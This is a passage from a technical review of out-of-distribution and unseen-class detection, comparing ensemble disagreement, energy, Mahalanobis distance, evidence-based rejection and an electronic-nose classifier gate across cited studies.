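$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) \leq -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log q_m.$$

If one member gives 0.9 and another 0.3, their losses average 0.65, while the loss of their mean, 0.6, is 0.51. The inequality also holds for known-class images, with $1-q_m$ in place of $q_m$. But it doesn't guarantee a better false-positive rate, and on random noise the averaged entropy did slightly worse than a single network.

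If this account is right, averaging should also improve other scores. Xia and Bouganis tried it with energy, which they compute from the raw class scores $v_k$ as $-\log \sum_k e^{v_k}$. Unlike softmax confidence, energy reflects how high the scores are. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as scores of −3 and −4, but the first pair has an energy of −2.3 and the second has an energy of 2.7. A single network's energy accepted 48% of unseen images on average. Averaging the energy over five networks reduced this to 43%, the best result in the comparison. The averaged energy still accepted 80% of images from the ImageNet classes that resemble known ones.

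### Whether the benefits of an ensemble need disagreement

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), reached a related conclusion from a different kind of test. Engineers had long assumed that ensembles give better warnings on unfamiliar data because their members disagree more there. Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

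$$U(\bar f) = \operatorname{Var}[f] + \mathbb{E}[U(f)], \qquad U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The variance measures how much the members disagree, and the other term is their average individual uncertainty. For the husky, each member's uncertainty is 0.18 and the variance is 0.32, so the averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As expected, the members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average individual uncertainty, the disagreement was nearly identical. The extra disagreement therefore came with uncertainty that the members already showed individually. Xia and Bouganis found much the same for known and unseen classes, except that textures produced slightly more disagreement than known-class images with the same average entropy.

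Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single wider network that had about the same error. Both improved on one small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. They found no reason, apart from convenience, to prefer an ensemble to a suitably chosen single network.

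This evidence bears only indirectly on unseen classes. The main tests used new, differently sourced or artificially damaged images of known classes, so a correct label was always available. The results show that disagreement adds little information about unfamiliar images in general, but an image whose class is not among the network's labels poses a different problem from a blurred photograph of a known class. Xia and Bouganis test unseen classes directly.

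### What happens to disagreement in larger models

Two years later, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) showed that disagreement can shrink as models grow, even on unseen classes. Kirsch took 24 networks that Jishnu Mukhoti had trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. He then grouped the networks and treated each group as one ensemble member, starting with 24 members of one network each, then 12 members of two, and ending with two members of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on the house numbers collapsed, and the AUROC of mutual information slowly declined.

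The collapse follows from averaging. The average of $k$ independently trained networks varies only one $k$-th as much as a single network does, so two groups of twelve give much more similar predictions than two individual networks. The disagreement has not gone away, because

$$I_{\text{all}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}.$$

It has moved inside the groups, where an engineer who compares only the groups' averaged predictions can't detect it.

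Kirsch suggests that a large network may act like such a group, with many internal parts whose outputs it averages. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In one test, he trained ensembles of ten simple networks of various widths on handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, including on pictures of clothing and house numbers, while accuracy stayed about the same. In another, he selected ten different subsets of a single wide network's weights. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch presents internal averaging as a hypothesis and accepts that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

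For the digit networks, the AUROC against clothing rose slightly with width even though disagreement on clothing fell, because disagreement on the digits fell as well. According to Kirsch, an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection deteriorated markedly for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. As with the extra training seeds, a threshold carried over from smaller networks would accept more images from unseen classes.

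### Ensembles that do disagree about unseen classes

In other settings, ensemble members disagree strongly about unseen classes. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained smaller ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them images of house numbers. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for an ensemble equals mutual information. In an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks, disagreement averaged 0.037 on known classes and 0.277 on house numbers, more than seven times as much.

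Subtracting the disagreement from the total entropy in their figures leaves an average member entropy of 0.10 on known classes and 0.55 on house numbers, about 5.5 times as high. Disagreement grew faster than this individual uncertainty, whereas in the ImageNet tests it added little. These averages do not show how well disagreement separates individual images.

The members' confidence may explain the difference. A network with ten known classes has fewer similar labels to spread its probability over than one with 200, and these networks were sure of their answers. If the members stay fairly confident on a house number, they can disagree. The good result on ImageNet-O, where the images also provoke confident answers, supports this explanation, but no study has varied only the number of classes. House numbers are also a far unseen class, unlike the viceroy.

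Disagreement also rose on damaged images of known classes, averaging 0.176 on CIFAR-10 photographs with the strongest artificial corruption, such as heavy blur. Deferring on these photographs is sensible, since the ensemble labelled only 57.5% of them correctly. But the person who receives the case cannot tell from high disagreement whether the image is hard to make out or belongs to a class the system has no label for.

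The main purpose of the study was to test BatchEnsemble, a cheap substitute for a true ensemble. All members share one large table of weights $W$, and each member $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, four separate networks need four million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 1,008,000. The saving left almost no disagreement: 0.002 on known classes and 0.010 on house numbers.

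| Model | Disagreement on known classes | Disagreement on house numbers | House numbers accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 32% |
| Separately trained ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 | 20% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 | 30% |

In a further test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same label, even on unfamiliar images. A system that relied on disagreement among such members to decide when to defer would rarely defer. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. They recommend that anyone who uses an ensemble designed to save computing resources measure how much its members differ.

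### Training members to disagree

Ordinary training does not control whether ensemble members disagree on unseen classes, so some researchers have tried to produce disagreement deliberately. The obvious way is to reward members for giving different predictions during training. On images of known classes, this also rewards errors, because each image has at most one correct label and two members that choose different labels can't both be right.

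*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), measured the effects of rewarding and penalising disagreement in nearly 600 ensembles. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but consistently harmed ensembles of larger ones, including ResNet-18, which is still modest in size. Penalising disagreement usually did not harm ensembles of larger networks and sometimes improved them.

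Their explanation starts from the fact that an ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a bonus for diversity. Large networks are right and confident about most known-class images, and on those images the bonus is tiny. Suppose two members both give the correct label 99% probability, and training pushes one of them down to 80%. The members' average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.117. The diversity bonus is only 0.006, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.111, about eleven times what it was. Small networks are less often confident and correct, so the same kind of training raises their loss less.

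Abe and colleagues also tried combining networks with different designs and training methods, instead of training similar networks to disagree. Across more than a thousand ensembles, this improved classification slightly, but using stronger networks helped much more, even though they disagreed less. An engineer who wants the most accurate ensemble will therefore tend to choose networks that agree. The experiments did not measure how well ensembles detect unseen classes, so the most accurate ensemble may not be the safest for deferral.

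When ensemble members disagree about an image that has a correct label, at least one of them is wrong. An image from an unseen class has no correct label among those the members were taught, so disagreement about it loses no correct answers. In *Novel Ensemble Diversification Methods for Open-Set Scenarios*, Farber, Goldenberg and colleagues (2022) therefore use a training loss that encourages members to disagree only on outliers. Their second method trains the members one after another and makes each disregard the image features that earlier members learned. If the first member recognises a bird by its colour, the next has to use something else, such as its shape. On seven datasets, the two methods were more accurate than earlier ways of making ensembles diverse.

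*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) later took up both ideas. During training, it identifies the image regions each member relies on and adds a loss that pushes members towards different regions. It reports better accuracy and detection on several standard benchmarks, and further gains after adding unfamiliar images to the training data. This doesn't contradict the drops in performance that Abe and colleagues found, since they studied only methods that force predictions apart, not ones that vary the features.

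Earlier methods that trained ensemble members to disagree in their predictions needed a separate set of unlabelled, unfamiliar images. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification* (2024) extends that approach to ImageNet scale and reports better detection of unfamiliar images there too. It scores how unfamiliar an image is by how diverse the members' predictions are.

When the method depends on a supplied set of unfamiliar images, the choice of images matters. Members trained to disagree about house numbers or textures may not disagree about a viceroy butterfly. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they used pictures of cups and skyscrapers to teach a network an "anything else" label. Covering the viceroy would probably require training on images of butterflies that look very much like monarchs, but members that learned to disagree about those might start to disagree about monarchs too.

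## Dogs, birds and aircraft that resemble a known class

Unseen classes that resemble a known class are also hard for novelty detection to identify. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the feature space, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

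Training did not require the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A network can tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck by its fur or its animal outline, and dogs have both. A feature that responded to muzzle shape would not have helped with the three known classes, though the network would have needed such a feature if dogs had been a fourth.

The same thing can happen with classes that look quite different to a person. In another of their experiments, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck", with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. Whether an unseen class counts as near therefore depends partly on which features the network needed to tell the known classes apart.

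Each of these experiments used a single network. The members of an ensemble learn somewhat different features, so one of them might separate dogs from cats. But if every member places the dogs among the cats, they all vote "cat", and the dogs lie close to the centre of the cat class in every member's feature space. Both safeguards then fail, as they do for the infected seeds in the worked example.

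### How much the features reveal

A low AUROC can mean that the features contain no information that distinguishes known from unseen images, or that the distance uses that information poorly. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of images labelled as known or unseen, then tested it on further images of both kinds. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the unseen class in advance. They call the classifier an Oracle and treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using those features can remove.

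The Oracle estimates the limit but doesn't strictly bound it, because it is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If an unseen class surrounded a known class, the Oracle would do no better than guessing, while distance from the centre would separate the two perfectly. In the tests on large image networks, though, the Oracle beat the best of six standard detectors every time. Curved boundaries don't necessarily help. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, linear classifiers trained with the answers had an average AUROC of 0.543, and small neural networks trained the same way had 0.542.

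Even when the features distinguish an unseen class from a known one, a distance computed over all of them can obscure the difference. Suppose a network computes 512 features, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an unseen class differs from a known class only in that one feature averages 3 higher. A detector that scored inputs by that feature alone would have an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all 512 features. It averages 512 for known inputs and 521 for unseen ones, but its standard deviation among known inputs is about 32. Because the difference of 9 is small compared with that variation, the AUROC drops to about 0.58. With 32 features instead of 512, it would be about 0.76.

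Li and colleagues measured this effect on four networks trained on ImageNet. They found the directions in which known and unseen features together varied most, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer design than the ResNets, the improvement closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle.

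An engineer can't copy this procedure, because choosing the directions requires images of the unseen class. The engineer also can't rely on directions chosen for one unseen class to work for another. The 32 directions that worked best for one collection of unseen objects worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal species.

### Larger models and different training

Larger models learn more features, so the Oracle's error should shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with the thousand known ones. The error fell with size, but very slowly. The largest network, ViT-G/14, trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data, still had an error above 5%, which means an Oracle AUROC below 0.95.

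Detectors that work without the answers also improved, but remained well short of the Oracle. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, the energy score accepted 85% of the ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 47% with ViT-G/14. Softmax confidence accepted 83% and 56%, respectively.

Part of the improvement in larger models may come from their training data. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues saw detection jump for models first trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the test images, while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The test classes were missing only from the second stage of training, so the jump is weak evidence of how well models detect classes missing from both stages. This kind of exposure doesn't always help, as the viceroys labelled "monarch" showed.

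Higher accuracy on known classes does not reliably mean better detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Across 21 detectors and eight test sets, the link between accuracy and detection did not hold in general. This qualifies the correlation of 0.65 that Galil and colleagues found across classifiers of many designs.

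Recent networks still fail when the images are difficult enough. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's validation photographs, tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors. Every combination accepted at least 64.4% of the unseen-class images at the usual threshold. EVA02-L, the classifier that did best on other collections, accepted an average of 21.2% on those collections and 65.0% on this benchmark. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier, so the failure doesn't result from choosing the wrong kind of detector.

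Some errors of this kind would matter little in practice. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), which combines features from several layers of a network, reports that its detector accepted a cruise liner as an "ocean liner" and a hot air balloon as a "balloon". The benchmark counts both as errors because it treats each pair as separate classes, but many people would accept either label. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call the whole task "notoriously ill-defined" in *ImageNet-OOD*, but their complaint is about a different confusion, between images of new classes and unfamiliar images of known ones.

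### Training on examples of "other"

Training on examples from outside the known classes might produce the right features if training on the known classes doesn't. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" label, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples, to the network that recognised keyboards and porcupines. The label worked reliably only for classes close to those examples.

The reason lies in what the extra label teaches the network to estimate. With equal numbers of known and "other" training images, the best possible estimate that an image $x$ is known is

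$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{known})}{p(x \mid \text{known}) + p(x \mid \text{other})},$$

where $p(x \mid \text{known})$ and $p(x \mid \text{other})$ are how often such an image occurs in each group. Only the ratio of the two matters. A hamster may be extremely rare in both groups, but if it is ten times less rare among the keyboards and porcupines than among the cups and skyscrapers, the network should call it known with a probability of 91%. Softmax confidence has the same weakness.

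A related method, outlier exposure, keeps the original labels and trains the network to give them equal probability on a supplied set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection for most collections of unseen classes but not for handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the unfamiliar photographs used in training. The training also made the network more than 10% less accurate on damaged or differently sourced photographs of the known classes.

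### How often the information is there but unused

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently found a gap like the one between the Oracle and ordinary detectors, but traced one apparent failure to a mistake in the test. On a collection of documents, the Mahalanobis distance detected memos with an AUROC of 0.555, although a linear classifier trained with labels separated them perfectly. The network's training data and the detector's reference examples both included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.937.

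This mistake doesn't explain the dogs, which were absent from training. It doesn't seem widespread either, since Balachandran found no sign of it in 24 standard pairs of known and unseen data.

With the mistake corrected, the Mahalanobis distance did fairly well on classes close to the known ones. When Balachandran withheld four kinds of document in turn, its AUROCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Posts about Macintosh hardware, the unseen class in a collection of newsgroup messages, were much harder to detect. The best detector that worked without labels had an AUROC of 0.57, while a linear classifier trained with them reached 0.91, so the features contained most of the information needed but the detectors couldn't use it.

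Balachandran proves that when classes follow bell curves with the same scatter, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends only on how far the unseen class lies from the known data, not on the direction. A classifier trained with labels can use the direction, as in the example with 512 features. Resemblance to a known class doesn't by itself determine the gap between the two methods. Balachandran withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as classes get closer, because the measure of closeness had itself come from a detector.

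Rescaling by ordinary variation can also make detection worse. The Mahalanobis distance heavily weights directions in which known examples hardly vary, and these may be unrelated to what makes an unseen class different. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with one that weights all directions equally. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, even though the new matrix described the known classes less well. Balachandran found that a similar change improved detection in most settings, and that about 90% of the useful difference lay in the 10% of directions with the most variation.

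### Checking the evidence for the predicted class

In bird and aircraft identification, many unseen classes resemble known ones. For example, a bird outside the label space can look like a nighthawk, and an unlisted aircraft can look like a C-47. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) focuses on unseen-class images that a classifier labels with at least 90% confidence. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would act on all of these labels without human review.

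Better features can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 features with DINOv2 features for aircraft images and used softmax confidence to decide which images to accept. The share of known images that were accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But the share accepted among unseen images that received a confident label also rose, from 48% to 87%.

Their own method, EGUR-A, leaves the network unchanged. The classifier first proposes a label, say "nighthawk". Four checks then compare the image's features with those of the training images:

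- *Support* is the distance to the nearest nighthawk training images, relative to a limit set separately for each class.
- *Uniqueness* compares that distance with the distance to the nearest images of any other class.
- *Neighbourhood purity* is the share of nighthawks among the image's nearest neighbours in the training data.
- *Prototype advantage* is how much closer the image lies to the average nighthawk than to the average of the next-best class.

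Each check gives a strength $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the weakest determines the local risk:

$$r_{\text{local}} = 1 - \min_j s_j.$$

In an invented example, the nearest nighthawks are 6 units away and the limit is 10, so support has a strength of 0.4. The nearest other class is 7.5 units away, a ratio of 0.8, which gives uniqueness a strength of 0.2 if the limit for the ratio is 1. Purity has a strength of 0.8 and prototype advantage 0.33. The local risk is one minus the lowest strength, or 0.8. Averaging the four strengths would have given a risk of 0.57, because the pure neighbourhood would have offset the close competitor. Chen and colleagues use the minimum to prevent this.

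A fifth quantity does not depend on the proposed label. Known images vary mostly along a limited number of directions in feature space, and the *residual* is the part of an image's features that those directions can't account for. After rescaling it to a risk between 0 and 1, EGUR-A combines it with the local risk:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{residual}}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.8 and a residual risk of 0.3, the bird's total risk is 0.70. The system accepts the label if the total is below a threshold and otherwise rejects the image as unknown.

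The weight $\alpha$ depends only on known images. If, relative to its average, the residual risk varies less across these images than the local risk does, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Otherwise, the rule tests five weights and sets $\alpha$ to 0.2 below the one that keeps the most correctly labelled known images at a given rejection rate. The resulting weights were 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for ImageNet.

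Chen and colleagues justify the reduction by 0.2 with a result on unseen aircraft, so it depends more on unseen classes than the rest of the rule does. Without the reduction, the system would have accepted 11.0% of the confidently labelled unseen aircraft instead of 7.1%. The car photographs are a fairer test because they were kept out of the design. On these, the rule chose the best of the five weights, but the system still accepted 38% of the confidently labelled unseen cars.

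### Results at equal rejection rates

Any detector accepts fewer unseen images if it rejects more of everything, so Chen and colleagues set every method to reject the same share of known images. The table shows the percentage of confidently labeled unseen images that each method accepted. The tests used 100 known and 100 unseen bird species, 50 known and 50 unseen types of aircraft, and 500 known and 980 difficult unseen ImageNet classes. ViM is an earlier method that combines the class scores with a residual.

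| Test | Known images rejected | Softmax confidence | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 24% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A had the lowest figure in all three tests, but it rejected many images. On aircraft, it accepted and correctly labelled only 27% of known images, so a person would have to do most of the work. At the more usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images, it accepted 49% of all unseen birds, compared with 62% for ViM and 82% for softmax confidence.

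EGUR-A's advantage is also limited to confidently labelled images. Across all unseen images, at the rejection rates in the table, softmax confidence accepted fewer birds than EGUR-A (9.7% against 11.6%), and ViM accepted fewer images than EGUR-A in the other two tests. Softmax confidence also had a higher AUROC on birds (0.85 against 0.81). Confident errors matter most in a system that already sends low-confidence cases to a person, and EGUR-A does better on those.

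Most of the benefit on aircraft and ImageNet seems to come from the residual. At the same rejection rates, the residual alone accepted 7.0% of the confidently labelled unseen aircraft and 32.3% of the ImageNet images, about the same as the full method or slightly less. On birds it accepted 33.8%, so the four checks made a real difference there. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 500 ImageNet classes overlap too much for an image's neighbours to be informative. They also report that the full method beats the residual on aircraft across a range of other thresholds. Combining the kinds of evidence gives some protection to an engineer who doesn't know which will work.

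EGUR-A rejected every image from a collection of textures, a far unseen class, in the tests with birds and aircraft. But Chen and colleagues accept that it can't separate an unseen class whose features fully overlap with those of a known one. It would probably reject few of the dogs that the network placed among the cats, because they have cats as neighbours, lie near the average cat and leave no unusual residual.

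### Adding noise to a trained network

Another approach examines how a network's output changes when its parameters do. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, applied it to network traffic from industrial control systems, where an unseen class may be a new kind of attack. They train one classifier and make seven or nine copies of it, each with random noise added to its parameters. In each layer, the noise has a standard deviation equal to $\lambda$ times that of the layer's own parameters. The score for an input is

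$$u = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(g(\bar p_k) - g(p_k)\big)^2}, \qquad g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the original classifier gives to class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ is the average of the probabilities that the noisy copies give to it.

The copies resemble a low-compute ensemble, but the system treats an input as unknown when its score is low, not when disagreement is high. Zhao and colleagues expect noise to shift the predictions for known inputs in a consistent direction, while the changes for unknown inputs are erratic and cancel out. The score measures how far the copies' average prediction moves from the original's, not how much the copies disagree. If the original gives a label 80% and two copies give it 70% and 90%, the score is zero because the average is still 80%. If both copies give it 60%, the score is well above zero, even though they agree.

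Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. On one of the three datasets, the best value of $\lambda$ was 4, which makes the noise four times as large as the ordinary spread of the parameters. Noise that large probably destroys most of what the network has learned, so the copies' average prediction should depend little on the input. The score would then mainly reflect how confident the original classifier was.

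The noise score failed on two of the three datasets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overlap between classes, since if an unseen class closely resembles a known one, noise affects both in much the same way. Balachandran also got poor results from switching off parts of a transformer and recording how its features changed. The resulting detector was worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance in ten of twelve settings. Adding noise to the network's internal signals did not help.

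To deal with the overlap, Zhao and colleagues add a second stage that learns from the inputs the system receives in use. It takes the inputs with the lowest scores as examples of "unknown" and trains a statistical classifier to separate them from the original training data. This classifier then picks out more unknowns from the remaining inputs. A decision tree trained on the enlarged set makes the final decision on the rest. The table gives the percentage of inputs handled correctly, counting both correct labels for known classes and correct rejections of unseen ones.

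| Dataset | Noise score only | With the statistical classifier | With the decision tree | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | 72.0% | 78.9% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| GAS | 73.0% | 93.4% | 82.4% | 95.3% |
| ELECTRA | 99.65% | 99.66% | 99.67% | 99.66% |

The second stage in effect builds the "anything else" class that Li and colleagues tried, but with examples from the unseen classes themselves instead of cups and skyscrapers. That is probably why it works so much better. It can't protect against the first few inputs from a new class, because the noise score must first catch some of them to provide examples. If all the inputs from an unseen class look like a known class, as the dogs did, the set of examples may never include any of them.

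The tests were also easier than real use would be. Zhao and colleagues tuned the noise level, the threshold and other settings separately for each dataset, using validation data that included a fifth of the examples from the unseen classes. An engineer with no examples of those classes can't tune a detector this way. Even with this tuning, the full system accepted about 11% of the unseen-class traffic in the GAS data as known.

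## An electronic nose that needs three classifiers to agree

An electronic nose is a set of gas sensors connected to a classifier. Each sensor's electrical resistance changes when it is exposed to certain vapours, and the classifier learns the pattern of readings that each smell produces. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran, 2026) describes one with fourteen sensor channels, built to recognise root diseases from the vapours of infected oak acorns. It accepts a label only when three classifiers agree. The three work in different ways, unlike the ensembles of similar networks tested on ImageNet. If different kinds of classifier make different mistakes, all three should agree on a wrong label less often.

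The data contain 330 readings for each of six classes: five pathogens and the growth medium without any pathogen. Siwek and colleagues withheld one pathogen at a time and trained the classifiers on the other five classes. They repeated this with five different divisions of the data, which makes 25 runs. Each of the three classifiers correctly labelled about 99% of the test readings from the known classes.

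### The gate comes before the novelty test

Each classifier gives a label and a score between 0 and 1:

- The neural network's score is its softmax confidence.
- The support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes, and does this for every pair. It converts a reading's position relative to these boundaries into a probability.
- The random forest consists of 300 decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Its score is the share of trees that vote for the winning class.

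The gate accepts a label if all three classifiers choose it and the lowest of their scores is at least 0.90. A score of 0.90 means something different for each classifier. The forest reaches it only when at least 270 trees agree, while the network can easily reach it even on a pathogen that wasn't in its training data. Siwek and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and don't treat the three scores as comparable probabilities.

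An accepted reading joins the training data for the next round, with the gate's label treated as correct. Only readings the gate rejects go on to the novelty test. If all three classifiers confidently give an unseen pathogen the same wrong label, no later stage checks the reading, and it becomes a training example with that label. *C-Score* (2026) describes this danger for self-training in general, where inputs from outside the label space can get confident labels and enter training just as inputs from known classes do.

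Such errors could also weaken the novelty test. Suppose the seed-sorting machine worked this way, with 300 training seeds of each class. All five members give weed C a probability of at least 0.97 of being B, so it would pass a gate set at 0.90. Adding 30 seeds scattered around weed C's position to the B examples would reduce the recomputed distance from weed C to the centre of B from 12.2 spreads to 4.1. Adding 300 would reduce it to 1.2, below the original threshold of 2.45. The novelty test would then miss weed C even if the gate began to reject it.

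The reverse order is more common. According to *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), most methods that learn from unlabelled data containing unseen classes first detect likely outliers and then limit their influence on training. This order has a drawback too, since a stricter filter also discards difficult examples of known classes, which are often the informative ones (*Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2026). Putting the gate first protects most known readings from the novelty test's false alarms.

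The test is fast enough to run on accepted readings. On Siwek and colleagues' processor, the novelty score took 0.067 milliseconds per reading, compared with about 15 milliseconds for the random forest.

### Results for the withheld pathogens

Siwek and colleagues tested each classifier's score separately as a detector of the withheld pathogen. They also tested energy, computed from the network's raw class scores, and the Mahalanobis distance in the network's five-dimensional feature space. The table gives the AUROC for each pathogen. The last row gives the share of withheld-pathogen readings that each score detected at a threshold meant to reject 5% of readings from known pathogens.

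| Withheld pathogen | Softmax confidence | Energy | Random forest | Support vector machine | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fusarium* | 0.926 | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| *Pythium* | 0.760 | 0.163 | 0.822 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
| *Phytophthora* | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.971 | 0.937 | 0.931 |
| *Cylindrocarpon* | 0.107 | 0.006 | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| *Rhizoctonia* | 0.222 | 0.427 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
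| Mean | 0.567 | 0.380 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.971 |
| Detected | 33% | 17% | 82% | 84% | 87% |

Softmax confidence was close to guessing on average. It detected *Fusarium* well, but the network was usually more confident on *Cylindrocarpon* and *Rhizoctonia* than on known classes. Yet the same network's features separated *Cylindrocarpon* from the known classes almost perfectly.

### One network, two opposite results

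The network computes the score for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the features $z$ of an input into a part that lies along the predicted class's weights $w$ and a remainder:

$$z = z_{\parallel} + z_{\perp}, \qquad z_{\parallel} = \frac{z^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

The predicted class's score depends only on $z_{\parallel}$. An input from an unseen class can therefore get a high score even if its remainder $z_{\perp}$ is very different from that of a member of the predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance uses both $z_{\parallel}$ and $z_{\perp}$.

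A large $z_{\parallel}$ can also mislead, because the score keeps rising as an input moves away from the other classes, as with weed C. This probably explains *Cylindrocarpon*. Its energy AUROC of 0.006 means its class scores were almost always higher than those of known readings, so the scores did separate it from them, but in the wrong direction. The network turns five features into five class scores, which need not lose any information. OpenMax, which compares those scores with the averages for each class, reached a mean AUROC of 0.928. The five scores still contained the information, but the softmax and energy formulas used it incorrectly.

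The failure resembles the extreme confidence of ReLU networks far from their training data, which Ulmer and Cinà also studied. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the class scores by a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) points out that temperature scaling doesn't prevent this extreme confidence. On the acorns, it gave an AUROC of 0.529.

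### Why the other two classifiers reacted

The support vector machine does not extend its confidence outwards in the same way. For two classes, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2} + b,$$

where the $x_i$ are training readings, $y_i$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of each reading, and $b$ is a constant. Each training reading's influence fades with distance. On the acorn data, $\gamma$ was about 0.071, so a training reading keeps 53% of its influence at a distance of 3, 8% at a distance of 6 and less than 0.1% at 10. Far from all the training data, only $b$ is left, and the classifier's probability settles at a fixed value that is often moderate.

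But it need not be moderate. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) proves that when a classifier separates one class from everything else, the region it labels as that class is finite only if $b$ is negative. In ordinary use, $b$ can have either sign. The electronic nose compares classes in pairs, so each comparison picks one of the two, even for a sample far from both.

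The random forest reacts for another reason, which is that its trees use different samples of the data and consider different sensors at each split. A smell that resembles one pathogen on some sensors and another on others can therefore divide their votes. But a tree gives the same answer throughout each of its outermost regions, however far the region extends. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) notes that this tends to make forests overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the good result on acorns is not a general rule.

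A classifier of a different type doesn't automatically help either. A nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the ten closest training readings vote, had an AUROC of only 0.643. Siwek and colleagues conclude that distance to neighbours is not enough without the network's features. But if the detector's score was the share of votes, a simpler explanation is that ten neighbours of one class give full confidence even when all ten are far away.

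How an ensemble combines its members also matters. Siwek and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.952 when they averaged the probabilities of the network and the support vector machine, but 0.763 when they multiplied them. Suppose the network gives one of two labels 99.99% and the support vector machine gives it 60%. The average is 80%, but the product, rescaled so that the two labels add up to one, is 99.99%, so the second classifier's lower score has almost no effect. The gate uses the lowest score, so one overconfident member can't get a label accepted on its own. Here the lowest score is 60%, and the gate would reject the reading.

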